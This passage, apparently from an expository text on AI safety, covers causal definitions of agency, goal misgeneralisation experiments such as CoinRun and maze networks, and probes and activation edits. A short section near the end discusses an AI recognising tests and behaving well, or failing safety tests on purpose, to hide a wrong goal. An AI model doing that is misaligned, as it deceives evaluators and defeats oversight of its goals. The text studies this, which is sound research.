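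*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the proofs. Random behaviour is a mixture of other behaviours, so its probability of success is an average of theirs, and at least one of them always does at least as well as the mixture. For instance, if granting a discount succeeds with probability 0.7 and refusing one with probability 0.5, tossing a coin to decide succeeds with probability 0.6 and is not optimal. If both succeed with probability 0.6, tossing a coin is optimal, but so is always granting the discount.

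Some interpretations single out one deterministic policy, for example by making any departure from it ruin every chance of success. Such an interpretation must never let the system become certain that it has succeeded, because any action would then be optimal. It must also keep every input possible as long as the system behaves optimally, because the system's response to an impossible input would not matter.

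A uniquely optimal policy can be random when a system's limited abilities restrict the policies it can use. Suppose a driver without memory passes two identical junctions, and gets home only by going straight at the first and turning at the second. Always turning and always going straight both fail. If the driver turns with probability q at each junction, the chance of getting home is (1 − q) × q, which is highest at q = ½. Tossing a coin at each junction is therefore the only optimal policy among those that need no memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem to show that random behaviour can be uniquely optimal within such a restricted class.

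They suspect that such limits on a system's abilities may help explain why some interpretations are more useful than others. Without these limits, the possible interpretations can differ much more than utility functions do in classical decision theory, where the usual ambiguities are fairly simple transformations such as a change of scale.

McGregor and colleagues give an example in which two interpretations differ in both beliefs and goals. An agent succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. If it fails, it enters environment Y. It cannot tell which environment it is in. Action A would bring another success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. Since the agent needs only one success, it should choose B.

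An observer who sees the agent choose B could say that the agent is certain it is in Y and still wants to succeed, or that it thinks it is probably in X but places no value on a second success. Both interpretations fit everything the agent does afterwards.

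## Finding decisions and goals by causal experiment

Most of the scores so far measure what a system does in an unchanging environment. Kenton and colleagues instead change the environment and check whether the system's policy changes with it. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that wants profit would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A system that is optimal only by accident would not adapt, so this definition excludes it, whereas a compression score may not exclude it.

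### A second node for each variable

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable to represent its mechanism, the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. If a shopkeeper's prices affect sales, the mechanism of sales is how customers respond to prices, and the mechanism of prices is the shopkeeper's pricing policy. In this mechanised causal graph, arrows can also run from one mechanism to another, because an agent's policy depends on how the world works. Many causal models rule out such arrows by assuming that mechanisms are independent.

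Intervening on a mechanism differs from intervening on a variable because the system can adapt to the changed mechanism. Suppose the shop trades for many weeks, and the shopkeeper learns only from earlier weeks. If an experimenter intervenes on a variable by making sales collapse in a single week, the shopkeeper's policy for that week is already settled. Making customers more sensitive to price in every week is a mechanism intervention, and a shopkeeper that wants profit will eventually change its prices in response. The experimenter measures the new policy by observing many weeks of trading after the shopkeeper has finished learning.

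To find out whether one node affects another, the experimenter holds all the other nodes fixed, changes the first node and checks whether the second responds. If it responds under at least one setting of the other nodes, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first node to the second.

### The mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The three variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, and their mechanisms are the mouse's policy, p and q respectively.

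If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. The difference between the two is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice changes whenever p or q alone crosses one half.

| | q < ½ (cheese probably left) | q = ½ | q > ½ (cheese probably right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < ½ (usually slips) | Right | Either | Left |
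| p = ½ | Either | Either | Either |
| p > ½ (usually moves as intended) | Left | Either | Right |

If the experimenter keeps p at 0.75 and lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse switches from right to left, so an arrow runs from the cheese mechanism to the policy. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 while q stays at 0.9 has the same effect, so another arrow runs from the ice mechanism to the policy. Lowering p only to 0.6 would not reveal this second dependence, because right would still be the best choice.

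The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate means from ends by marking some arrows between mechanisms as terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions.

1. V's mechanism still responds after the experimenter cuts all of W's effects on other variables. This shows that W matters for its own sake.
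2. V's mechanism no longer responds after the experimenter cuts all of V's effects on other variables. This shows that V responds because of its consequences, and not through some fixed physical link.

The experimenter makes these cuts by changing mechanisms, so that the system can adapt to them.

The middle column and row of the table show the result of each cut. Setting q to ½ makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. In that column, the mouse has no reason to respond to p, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal. Setting p to ½ makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, so in that row the mouse has no reason to respond to q. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph that could be cut, so the arrow from the cheese is terminal.

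MEG cannot make this distinction here because the mouse's position screens off the cheese from its choice, so the mouse scores at least as high for wanting to be in a certain position as for wanting cheese. MEG can, however, be given a sign to separate seeking from avoiding. The arrows don't show this difference, since a mouse that avoided cheese would have left and right swapped throughout the table but produce the same graph. The experimenter has to look at the mouse's choices to see which outcome it prefers.

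### Labelling decisions, utilities and agents

One algorithm runs these experiments to find the arrows and the terminal edges. Another then uses the terminal edges to label the variables:

- A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism.
- A variable is a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism.
- Any other variable is a chance variable.
- Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, directly or through others.

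The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance variable. If no mechanism responds to any other, the graph contains no agents.

A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting from a graph with labelled decisions and utilities and adding the mechanism arrows that these imply. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, relabelling the result restores the original graph. However, converting a mechanised graph to a labelled graph and back can lose arrows that lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

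Losing such an arrow can matter for safety. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier proposed with others to remove a content recommender's incentive to change users' opinions by having it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of their original opinions, instead of actual clicks. But if developers train the user model on past clicks, a change in how recommendations influence people will change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender may then still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, which is visible in the mechanised graph but not in the ordinary one.

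### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct graph under five assumptions. The right-hand column gives examples of what can go wrong when each assumption fails.

| Assumption | Possible error without it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions and utilities form one group linked by cause and effect, with no links to another agent's group | Two agents merge, one agent splits in two, or an agent disappears |
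| Every agent makes the best choice in every situation, whatever the mechanisms | An agent that fails to adapt goes undetected |
| An agent always breaks ties in the same way | An arbitrary switch between equally good choices looks like a response |
| Only decisions have terminal edges leading into their mechanisms | Something else counts as a decision |
| The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way | The available changes are too small to reveal an arrow |

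The mouse example also works under a weaker assumption than that the mouse always makes the best choice. Suppose the mouse follows the soft-optimal rule with β = 5, and cheese is worth 1. It then goes right with probability 0.88 at the original settings and 0.12 when q falls to 0.1. If either p or q is ½, it goes right with probability 0.5, whatever the other value is. The algorithms would therefore find the same arrows and labels for this imperfect mouse, given enough observations to measure its policy.

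The assumption about separate groups fails if two agents want the same thing. In one example, a person and a robot assistant each make two decisions. The person knows their own preferences, while the robot sees only what the person does. All four decisions affect one shared utility. The algorithm finds the right mechanism arrows, but terminal edges connect every decision to the same utility, so it assigns all four decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a later version might separate the two agents by checking whether the supposed single agent's decision rules depend on one another in a circle.

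The assumption also fails if a decision affects its maker's utility only by changing someone else's policy. In a constructed example, a supplier chooses the quality of its goods and gets paid whenever a buyer orders. The buyer cannot inspect the goods before ordering, so quality directly affects only the buyer's satisfaction. A supplier that always sends bad goods will still lose orders, because the buyer will learn to stop ordering. But the graph has no path from quality to payment, so the algorithm labels both as chance variables and fails to identify the supplier as an agent.

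### An actor and a critic

The number of agents can also depend on the level of description. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses an action. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version in which the actor chooses only once, and its action affects the state of the world and so the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that estimate and the actual reward.

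Suppose action 1 earns an expected reward of 0.9 and action 0 earns 0.2. An accurate critic estimates these rewards correctly, and the actor chooses action 1. If the experimenter swaps the rewards, the critic's estimates swap too and the actor chooses action 0. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's estimates at their old values, the actor still chooses action 1. The actor's policy therefore responds to the rewards only through the critic's estimates.

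The fine-grained graph has two agents, an actor whose goal is a high estimate and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. Neither has reward as its goal. The coarse graph keeps only the action, the state and the reward, and it has one agent, whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues call both graphs accurate descriptions of the same system.

The choice of graph affects predictions about what the system will try to influence. An apparently reasonable alternative keeps the critic as an agent but treats the actor as an ordinary mechanism. A standard analysis of that graph implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, a conclusion Kenton and colleagues reject as plainly wrong. In the coarse graph, the system does have such an incentive. Getting the same answer from the fine graph would require a theory of two agents' joint incentives, which Kenton and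 colleagues left for later work.

### Testing whether a coarse agent is faithful

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note that the earlier paper gave no argument for the coarse graph, and they supply one. They call a coarse model a valid abstraction if it gives the same probabilities for the coarse variables as the fine model does, both without intervention and under every intervention that the mapping between the two models covers. They prove that the coarse actor-critic model meets this definition, because the actor and critic together choose whichever action has the higher expected reward.

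The proof covers only interventions on the action, the state and the reward. Suppose someone tampers with the critic so that it gives 0.2 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 0, while the true rewards stay at 0.9 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 0. The actor now chooses action 0, and the expected reward falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The coarse model cannot represent this change because it has no variable for the critic. Anyone who might need to repair or defend the critic therefore needs the fine level, even though the coarse level is valid for its own variables.

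Jørgensen and colleagues also show that two agents with the same utility need not form one agent. In their example, each agent chooses 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If each makes the best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck at 0, because changing alone would earn nothing. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The labelling algorithm would merge the two agents, but the abstraction test keeps them separate. They do pass as one agent if each assumes the other will adapt, since both then choose 1. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

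Another of their theorems gives conditions under which a coarse level cannot introduce agency. Suppose the fine mechanisms behind a coarse variable never respond to other mechanisms, and the coarse-graining preserves every distinction among that variable's causes. Then the variable is not an agent at the coarse level, except in the trivial sense that anything is optimal for a constant utility function. The theorem also assumes that fine interventions can produce every setting of the coarse mechanisms.

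Suppose a device refuses large orders and accepts small and medium ones, but the coarse description merges medium and large orders. If large orders become more common, the device will refuse a higher proportion of the merged category, which could be mistaken for a change in its policy. The definition of a terminal edge guards against this mistake, because the proportion would rise even if refusals had no effect on anything.

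To test approximate abstractions, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate these changes into a utility function for each country. They then treated the countries as agents and predicted how much each would pollute. The table compares the average error of these predictions over 500 new interventions with that of a baseline that ignored the changes in preferences.

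| Voting rule | Error | Baseline error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total outcome, with payments that reward honest votes | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for the median vote is the most informative. Under the rule with payments, the citizens' utilities add up to a function of exactly the form that the experimenters assumed for countries, so they knew in advance that an exact abstraction existed. When a randomly chosen citizen decides, the country's behaviour is hard to predict from a fixed utility function, because the next citizen chosen can have different preferences.

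### Frozen policies and training processes

Most reinforcement learning systems would change their policy only if someone retrained them. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the policy together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy alone. If the ice changes so that p falls from 0.75 to 0.25, a mouse with a frozen policy keeps choosing right and gets the cheese only 30% of the time. A retrained mouse chooses left and gets it 70% of the time.

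In a discussion of the paper, the researcher Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He distinguished such cases from "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or retrained, according to Kenton and colleagues' post. He counted humans among these but said his ideas about them were only half developed.

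Language models complicate the distinction because they can adapt without retraining. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn the causal definition into a matter of degree. They ask how a system generates actions towards an objective, how it represents the outcomes of those actions, and how it adapts when those outcomes change. A thermostat still does not qualify, but a language model does to some degree, because it uses the earlier conversation to adjust its responses without changing its parameters.

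Whether such a model has a frozen policy depends on what counts as its input. Suppose Claudius reads a message saying that customers no longer mind high prices. If the input is the entire text so far, the message doesn't change the network's rule for turning text into replies. If the input is only the customer's latest request, the message may change Claudius's pricing policy. The same weights could therefore fail the causal test when we describe the network and pass it when we describe the character they produce.

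### Variables outside the graph

The labels also depend on which variables the graph includes. Suppose an experimenter records the mouse's choice and position but leaves out the cheese, which is still on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse still responds to changes in p, and it stops responding if its choice no longer affects its position. Because position affects nothing else in the graph, the algorithm labels it a utility, and the mouse seems to want to be on the right. It would seem to want to be on the left if the cheese were usually there.

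Kenton and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

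They consider all three descriptions reasonable. For example, someone who ignores the readings can still say that the designer chose a blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer.

Adding variables to a causal graph can correct a mistake about a system's goal, but it can also remove a valid goal. When we add the cheese to the mouse's graph, we discover that the mouse's position was only a means of getting the cheese. When we add the critic to the coarse actor-critic graph, the goal of reward disappears, although it was a valid description of the whole system. Putting both levels in one graph doesn't solve this problem. Kenton and colleagues advise that variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. A coarse variable breaks this rule if the graph also contains the fine variables that determine it.

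*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on four arbitrary choices: where the system ends, which causal variables to use, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. It proposes that only systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing have genuine agency. The causal method depends less on perspective than the objection suggests. The experiments do not determine which variables to choose, but once someone has chosen them, the experimental results are facts about the system.

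In the discussion of his and his colleagues' post, Kenton said he expected coarse-graining to preserve whether there are any agents, but not how many there are or which variables are decisions and utilities. He had no results to support this. His expectation cannot hold for every choice of variables, because a graph that contains only the mouse's choice has no other mechanism for the mouse to respond to.

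### What the experiments require

The experimenter must be able to measure and change every mechanism, and the system must be able to learn of each change. If the system adapts only through training, the experimenter must retrain it under each combination of mechanisms. Measuring a policy exactly would take infinitely many observations.

The number of experiments also grows quickly. Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but this seems to count only the pairs to compare. To rule out an arrow between two nodes, the basic method has to test that pair under every setting of all the other nodes. Three variables have six nodes, so with two settings per node the method needs up to 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments. With ten variables, it needs up to 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10 million. Faster methods exist, but they need further assumptions.

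Carey's main objection was that a physical system does not come divided into variables and mechanisms, and he doubted that there is an objectively right answer about what counts as a policy. Everitt replied that repeated interactions provide a natural division. If a gambler plays the same slot machines many times, each choice and payout is a variable, and the patterns across rounds are the mechanisms. Roman Leventov, another commenter on Kenton and colleagues' post, argued that this division fails for agents that can reflect on their policy and change it after a single event. Claudius might do this after one angry message from Seymour Cash, which would leave no stable policy to measure between changes.

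Leventov also argued that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism separately from its variable, the mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination. Everitt agreed that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He thought the experiments were valuable mainly because they are possible in principle, which gives claims about agents a definite meaning even if nobody runs the experiments.

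## Separating rival goals in new situations

Mechanism interventions often mean retraining a system after each change to its environment. It takes less work to put the finished system in a situation that was absent from its training and record what it does. Such a test can distinguish between two goals only if pursuing them would lead to different actions in that situation.

Rival goals may never predict different actions during training. Suppose an agent learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. Its goal may be to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. Any route that achieves one achieves the other at the same moment, so the soft-optimal rule gives each action the same probability under either goal. Both goals therefore encode the training record in the same number of bits, however long it is, and the comparison depends only on the bits needed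 to state each goal. If "go right" takes 10 bits fewer than "get the coin", it is favored by about 1,000 to one, whether the agent has played one level or a million. Those odds come from the observer's choice of language, and the training algorithm may find a different goal easier to learn.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that goal-environment ambiguity in training can produce an agent that pursues an unintended goal in other environments. No test can resolve some ambiguities, such as whether an agent's utilities are all twice as large and its β half as large. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish these from experimental ambiguities, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the agent has met but to different behaviour in some other situation.

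### Expected evidence per trial

Let P_A(x) and P_B(x) be the probabilities that goals A and B give to outcome x of a trial. If A is the right description, the expected evidence for it from one trial is

D(A ‖ B) = Σ P_A(x) × log₂ [P_A(x) / P_B(x)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here the average number of bits by which A's predictions beat B's. In training, the two goals lead to the same predictions, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and the expected evidence is zero.

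Now move the coin into a side passage. Suppose an agent that wants the coin takes it 90% of the time, and one that wants to go right takes it 10% of the time. Each coin taken multiplies the odds for the coin goal by 9, which is 3.17 bits, and each coin missed divides them by 9. If the agent wants the coin, the expected evidence is

0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 = 2.54 bits per trial.

Four trials yield about 10 bits on average, enough to cancel the 1,000-to-one lead. The yield drops quickly as the predictions get closer. When they are 0.6 and 0.4, each trial yields about 0.12 bits on average, so 10 bits takes about 85 trials. An unreliable agent therefore provides little evidence per trial, even in a well-designed situation.

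An experimenter can design a test by writing down what each goal predicts in several possible situations and choosing the situation with the highest divergence between the predictions. It helps to calculate the divergence in both directions, because the two values can differ. If goal A predicts that the agent will get a coin 50% of the time and goal B predicts 99%, a trial yields 2.3 bits of evidence on average if A is right but only 0.9 if B is. The situation should otherwise resemble training, so that the agent can still do what either goal requires.

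### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the coin experiment in CoinRun, a game in which a program generates new levels full of obstacles and enemies. In training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to a random place the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds more examples, including one with the language model Gopher. The first four rows of the table come from Langosco and colleagues and the last three from Shah and colleagues.

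| Task | In training | In the test | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran on to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward at a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Two chests for every key | Two keys for every chest | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
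| Apples and monsters | 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | 200 steps, with the monsters often destroyed early | Kept collecting shields instead of apples |
| Coloured spheres | A guide visits them in the right order | A guide visits them in a wrong order | Followed the guide and lost points |
| Sums with unknowns | Ten examples with two unknowns each | A sum with no unknowns | Asked for the value of a number already in the sum |

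More varied training often removed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made CoinRun agents much more likely to pursue it. In the environment with monsters, an agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

Random placement turns out to be a weak test in CoinRun, because many of the coins lie on the way to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a policy that only moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. A third agent, which they trained to seek the coin with their company's own algorithm, collected it in 71.70%. If we use 0.717 and 0.555 as the predictions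 of the two goals, a level yields about 0.08 bits, roughly a thirtieth of the yield in the side-passage example. (The company presents its algorithm as a solution to goal misgeneralisation. But the third agent explored and trained in the test environment, relied on a person to choose between two candidate rewards, and still missed more than a quarter of the coins.)

The standard agent's behavior after it had passed a coin was more informative. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. An agent whose goal was the coin would have turned back.

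### Unable or unwilling

An agent may also miss a moved coin because it has trouble reaching it. Suppose an agent wants the coin but is bad at moving left, and reaches it only 30% of the time. An observer who still expects a 90% success rate under the coin goal and 10% under its rival will gain an average of 0.7 × 3.17 − 0.3 × 3.17 = 1.27 bits of evidence per trial for the wrong goal.

To guard against this, Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is capable of the intended goal in the test setting. By capable they mean that it could quickly learn to achieve the goal there, for example with a little fine-tuning, though they call this definition provisional. Their agent among the coloured spheres shows the difference between losing an ability and goal misgeneralisation. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, so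 it had lost an ability. When they gave it a misleading guide, it still moved skilfully around obstacles, but its score fell.

Langosco and colleagues instead used the agent and device mixtures, with every accessible square of a small grid as a possible goal. Lower scores mean a better fit. A policy that went to the place where its target used to be scored 14.1 nats as an agent and 30 as a device, so it is almost certainly an agent. A policy that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. They put the probability that it was an agent at about 7%.

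A later study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), added two controls for skill to tests of this kind. Its policies performed well in levels where the intended and rival goals agree, so they had the basic skills. In levels where the goals disagree, the policies that did badly on the intended goal did well on the rival one, which also requires skill.

For language models, the ability-adjusted score from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* serves the same purpose. In the paper's block-building tests, every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The longer text did not explain the drop. Another task replaced one action in five with a random one and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to one status update in five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made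 mistakes but did nearly as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower as instructed, yet did no better than the other models on the full task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and the order mostly held for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that the score measures something stable about each model, although every task involved blocks and none of the models is newer than spring 2025. The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and either aim conflicts with measuring each block many times. A low score would then be correct about the assigned goal but would not identify the goal that displaced it.

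### Goals that depend on the situation

Each of two rival goals may correctly predict a system's behavior some of the time. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 new mazes and looked at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top right corner. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after controlling for the number of steps to it.

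The goal that fits the network best therefore varies from maze to maze. An experimenter who placed the cheese close to the decision square would tend to conclude that the network's goal is to reach the cheese, while one who placed it far away might conclude that the goal is to reach the corner. Testing many positions reveals that the best-fitting goal depends on this distance. A single utility function that gives more weight to nearby cheese might describe the pattern, but it would take more bits to state than either simple goal.

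An agent can also change during a test because it is still learning. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earns reward by felling trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first it was so bad at felling that getting faster always increased its reward. Once it was good enough to clear the land, it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. Scoring one goal over the whole run would average two different policies. Freezing the parameters during a test prevents this kind of change, but it is not enough for language models, because the wording of a test can lead the model to act as a different character.

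### A goal that nobody listed

Moving the coin can separate "get the coin" from "go right", but not "go right" from a third possible goal, "go to the wall at the end", because those two predict the same behaviour wherever the coin is. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right.

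Their agent was an actor-critic system, and its two parts had learned different things. In 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate peaked just before it did so. The critic's estimates fit the goal of being at the wall, while the actor's behaviour fits the goal of going right. In training, "seeks the coin" described the whole system as well as either of these goals did. In the new situations, that whole-system description was wrong, and the actor and critic each needed a different one.

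Bayes' rule can't be used to identify a goal that is missing from the list, but if all the listed goals fit the behaviour poorly in absolute terms, one may be missing. In the repeat by Armstrong and colleagues, the gap between 59.13% and 55.50% over 50,000 levels amounts to nearly 200 bits of evidence that the agent was not just moving right at random. An observer whose only other hypothesis was "wants the coin" might take this as support for it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends and so survived to pass more coins.

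Sometimes an agent's goal falls between two of the listed candidates. The agent that trained for 25 steps with monsters could have learned to prefer shields always, or only while monsters were around. In the long test, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent that trained on long episodes, but it still collected some apples.

### A system that recognises the test

Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal might behave as its developers want, or fail a safety test on purpose, if doing so served that goal. They did not test for this, but we can calculate how much it would matter.

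Suppose an agent wants to go right but behaves as if it wants the coin whenever it recognises a test, which it does 80% of the time. It takes the coin with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. An observer comparing only the two original hypotheses gains 0.74 × 3.17 − 0.26 × 3.17 = 1.52 bits of evidence per trial for the coin goal, so a longer test makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the observer adds the hypothesis of an agent that recognises tests, the evidence favours the correct hypothesis, but by only 0.15 bits per trial, and by zero if the agent recognises every test.

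Tests would again provide evidence about the system's goal if the system could not tell them from ordinary use. Observers with access to more than the system's outward behaviour can also look for the goal in its internal activations.

### Maps, plans and edited activations

Mini and colleagues studied the activations about halfway through the maze network, which form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16 numbers. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

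Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues scored this effect by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the route to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Real cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. Targets far from the path to the top right corner were harder to reach.

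These interventions are good evidence that the channels help determine the route. Mini and colleagues describe what they found as representations of a goal, but the edits are also consistent with an interpretation in which raising an activation changes where the network registers cheese, but not its tendency to approach cheese. In the terms of the intentional stance, that would be a change of belief, not desire.

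Arghal and colleagues used small classifiers, called probes, to decode GPT-OSS-20B's rough map of its grid. The probes predicted the contents of each square from the model's activations. A non-linear probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was worse at locating walls.

Such a map could help distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Some of these matches may be accidental, since there are only four moves and often two are equally good. Across all moves, the decoded map predicted behaviour slightly worse than the real grid did, with 82.5% of moves optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real one, averaged over the grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to reducing a blurred map to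 a single best guess about where the agent and goal are. The probe results support the idea that bad maps cause some of the errors, but the decoded map does not yet give a better overall description of the agent's behaviour than "heads for the goal on the real grid".

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Just before the model began its written reasoning, the best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time, but the model's longer plans and its map of the grid were harder to decode.

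A probe can read information that does not influence the model's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. The model's actions changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. This is much weaker causal evidence than the result of editing a single activation in the maze network.

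### What robust behaviour implies

A system that does well in many new situations must have learned something about how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that keeps choosing well after an experimenter intervenes on the variables in its environment. For almost all environments, the experimenter can then use the agent's choices to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that affect its utility.

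The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose action A is better by 3 units after one intervention, and action B is better by 1 unit after another. The experimenter applies the first intervention with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. As q rises, an optimal agent switches from B to A at q = 0.25, where 3q = 1 − q. Someone who did not know the two advantages could infer from the switch that one is three times the other. Enough of these switches determine the whole model. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed model contains errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

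The theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, such as predictions, so it leaves out agents that walk through mazes. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to decisions that alter the environment.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goal instead of the environment. Its agent receives goals as instructions and has to achieve many goals made up of several steps. The experimenter asks it to achieve either of two incompatible goals and infers from its choice which one is more likely to succeed. Suppose the mouse on ice, which slips on a quarter of its moves, must first bet on whether it will slip more than k times in its next 100 moves or at most k times. A competent mouse bets on more than k while k is below about 25 and on at most k from there on, so the experimenter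 can estimate how slippery the ice is from the value of k at which the mouse switches.

If the true probability of a transition is P, the agent handles goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.25 and n = 101, the bound is 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.09 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The method recovers nothing from an agent that is only good at reaching goals in a single step, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that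 see only part of their environment.

Neither theorem identifies a goal, because Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known, and Richens and colleagues assume that the experimenter supplies the goals. Richens and colleagues describe their method as the missing counterpart to planning and inverse planning. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse planning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. They also stress that the model can be recovered from the policy, but this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

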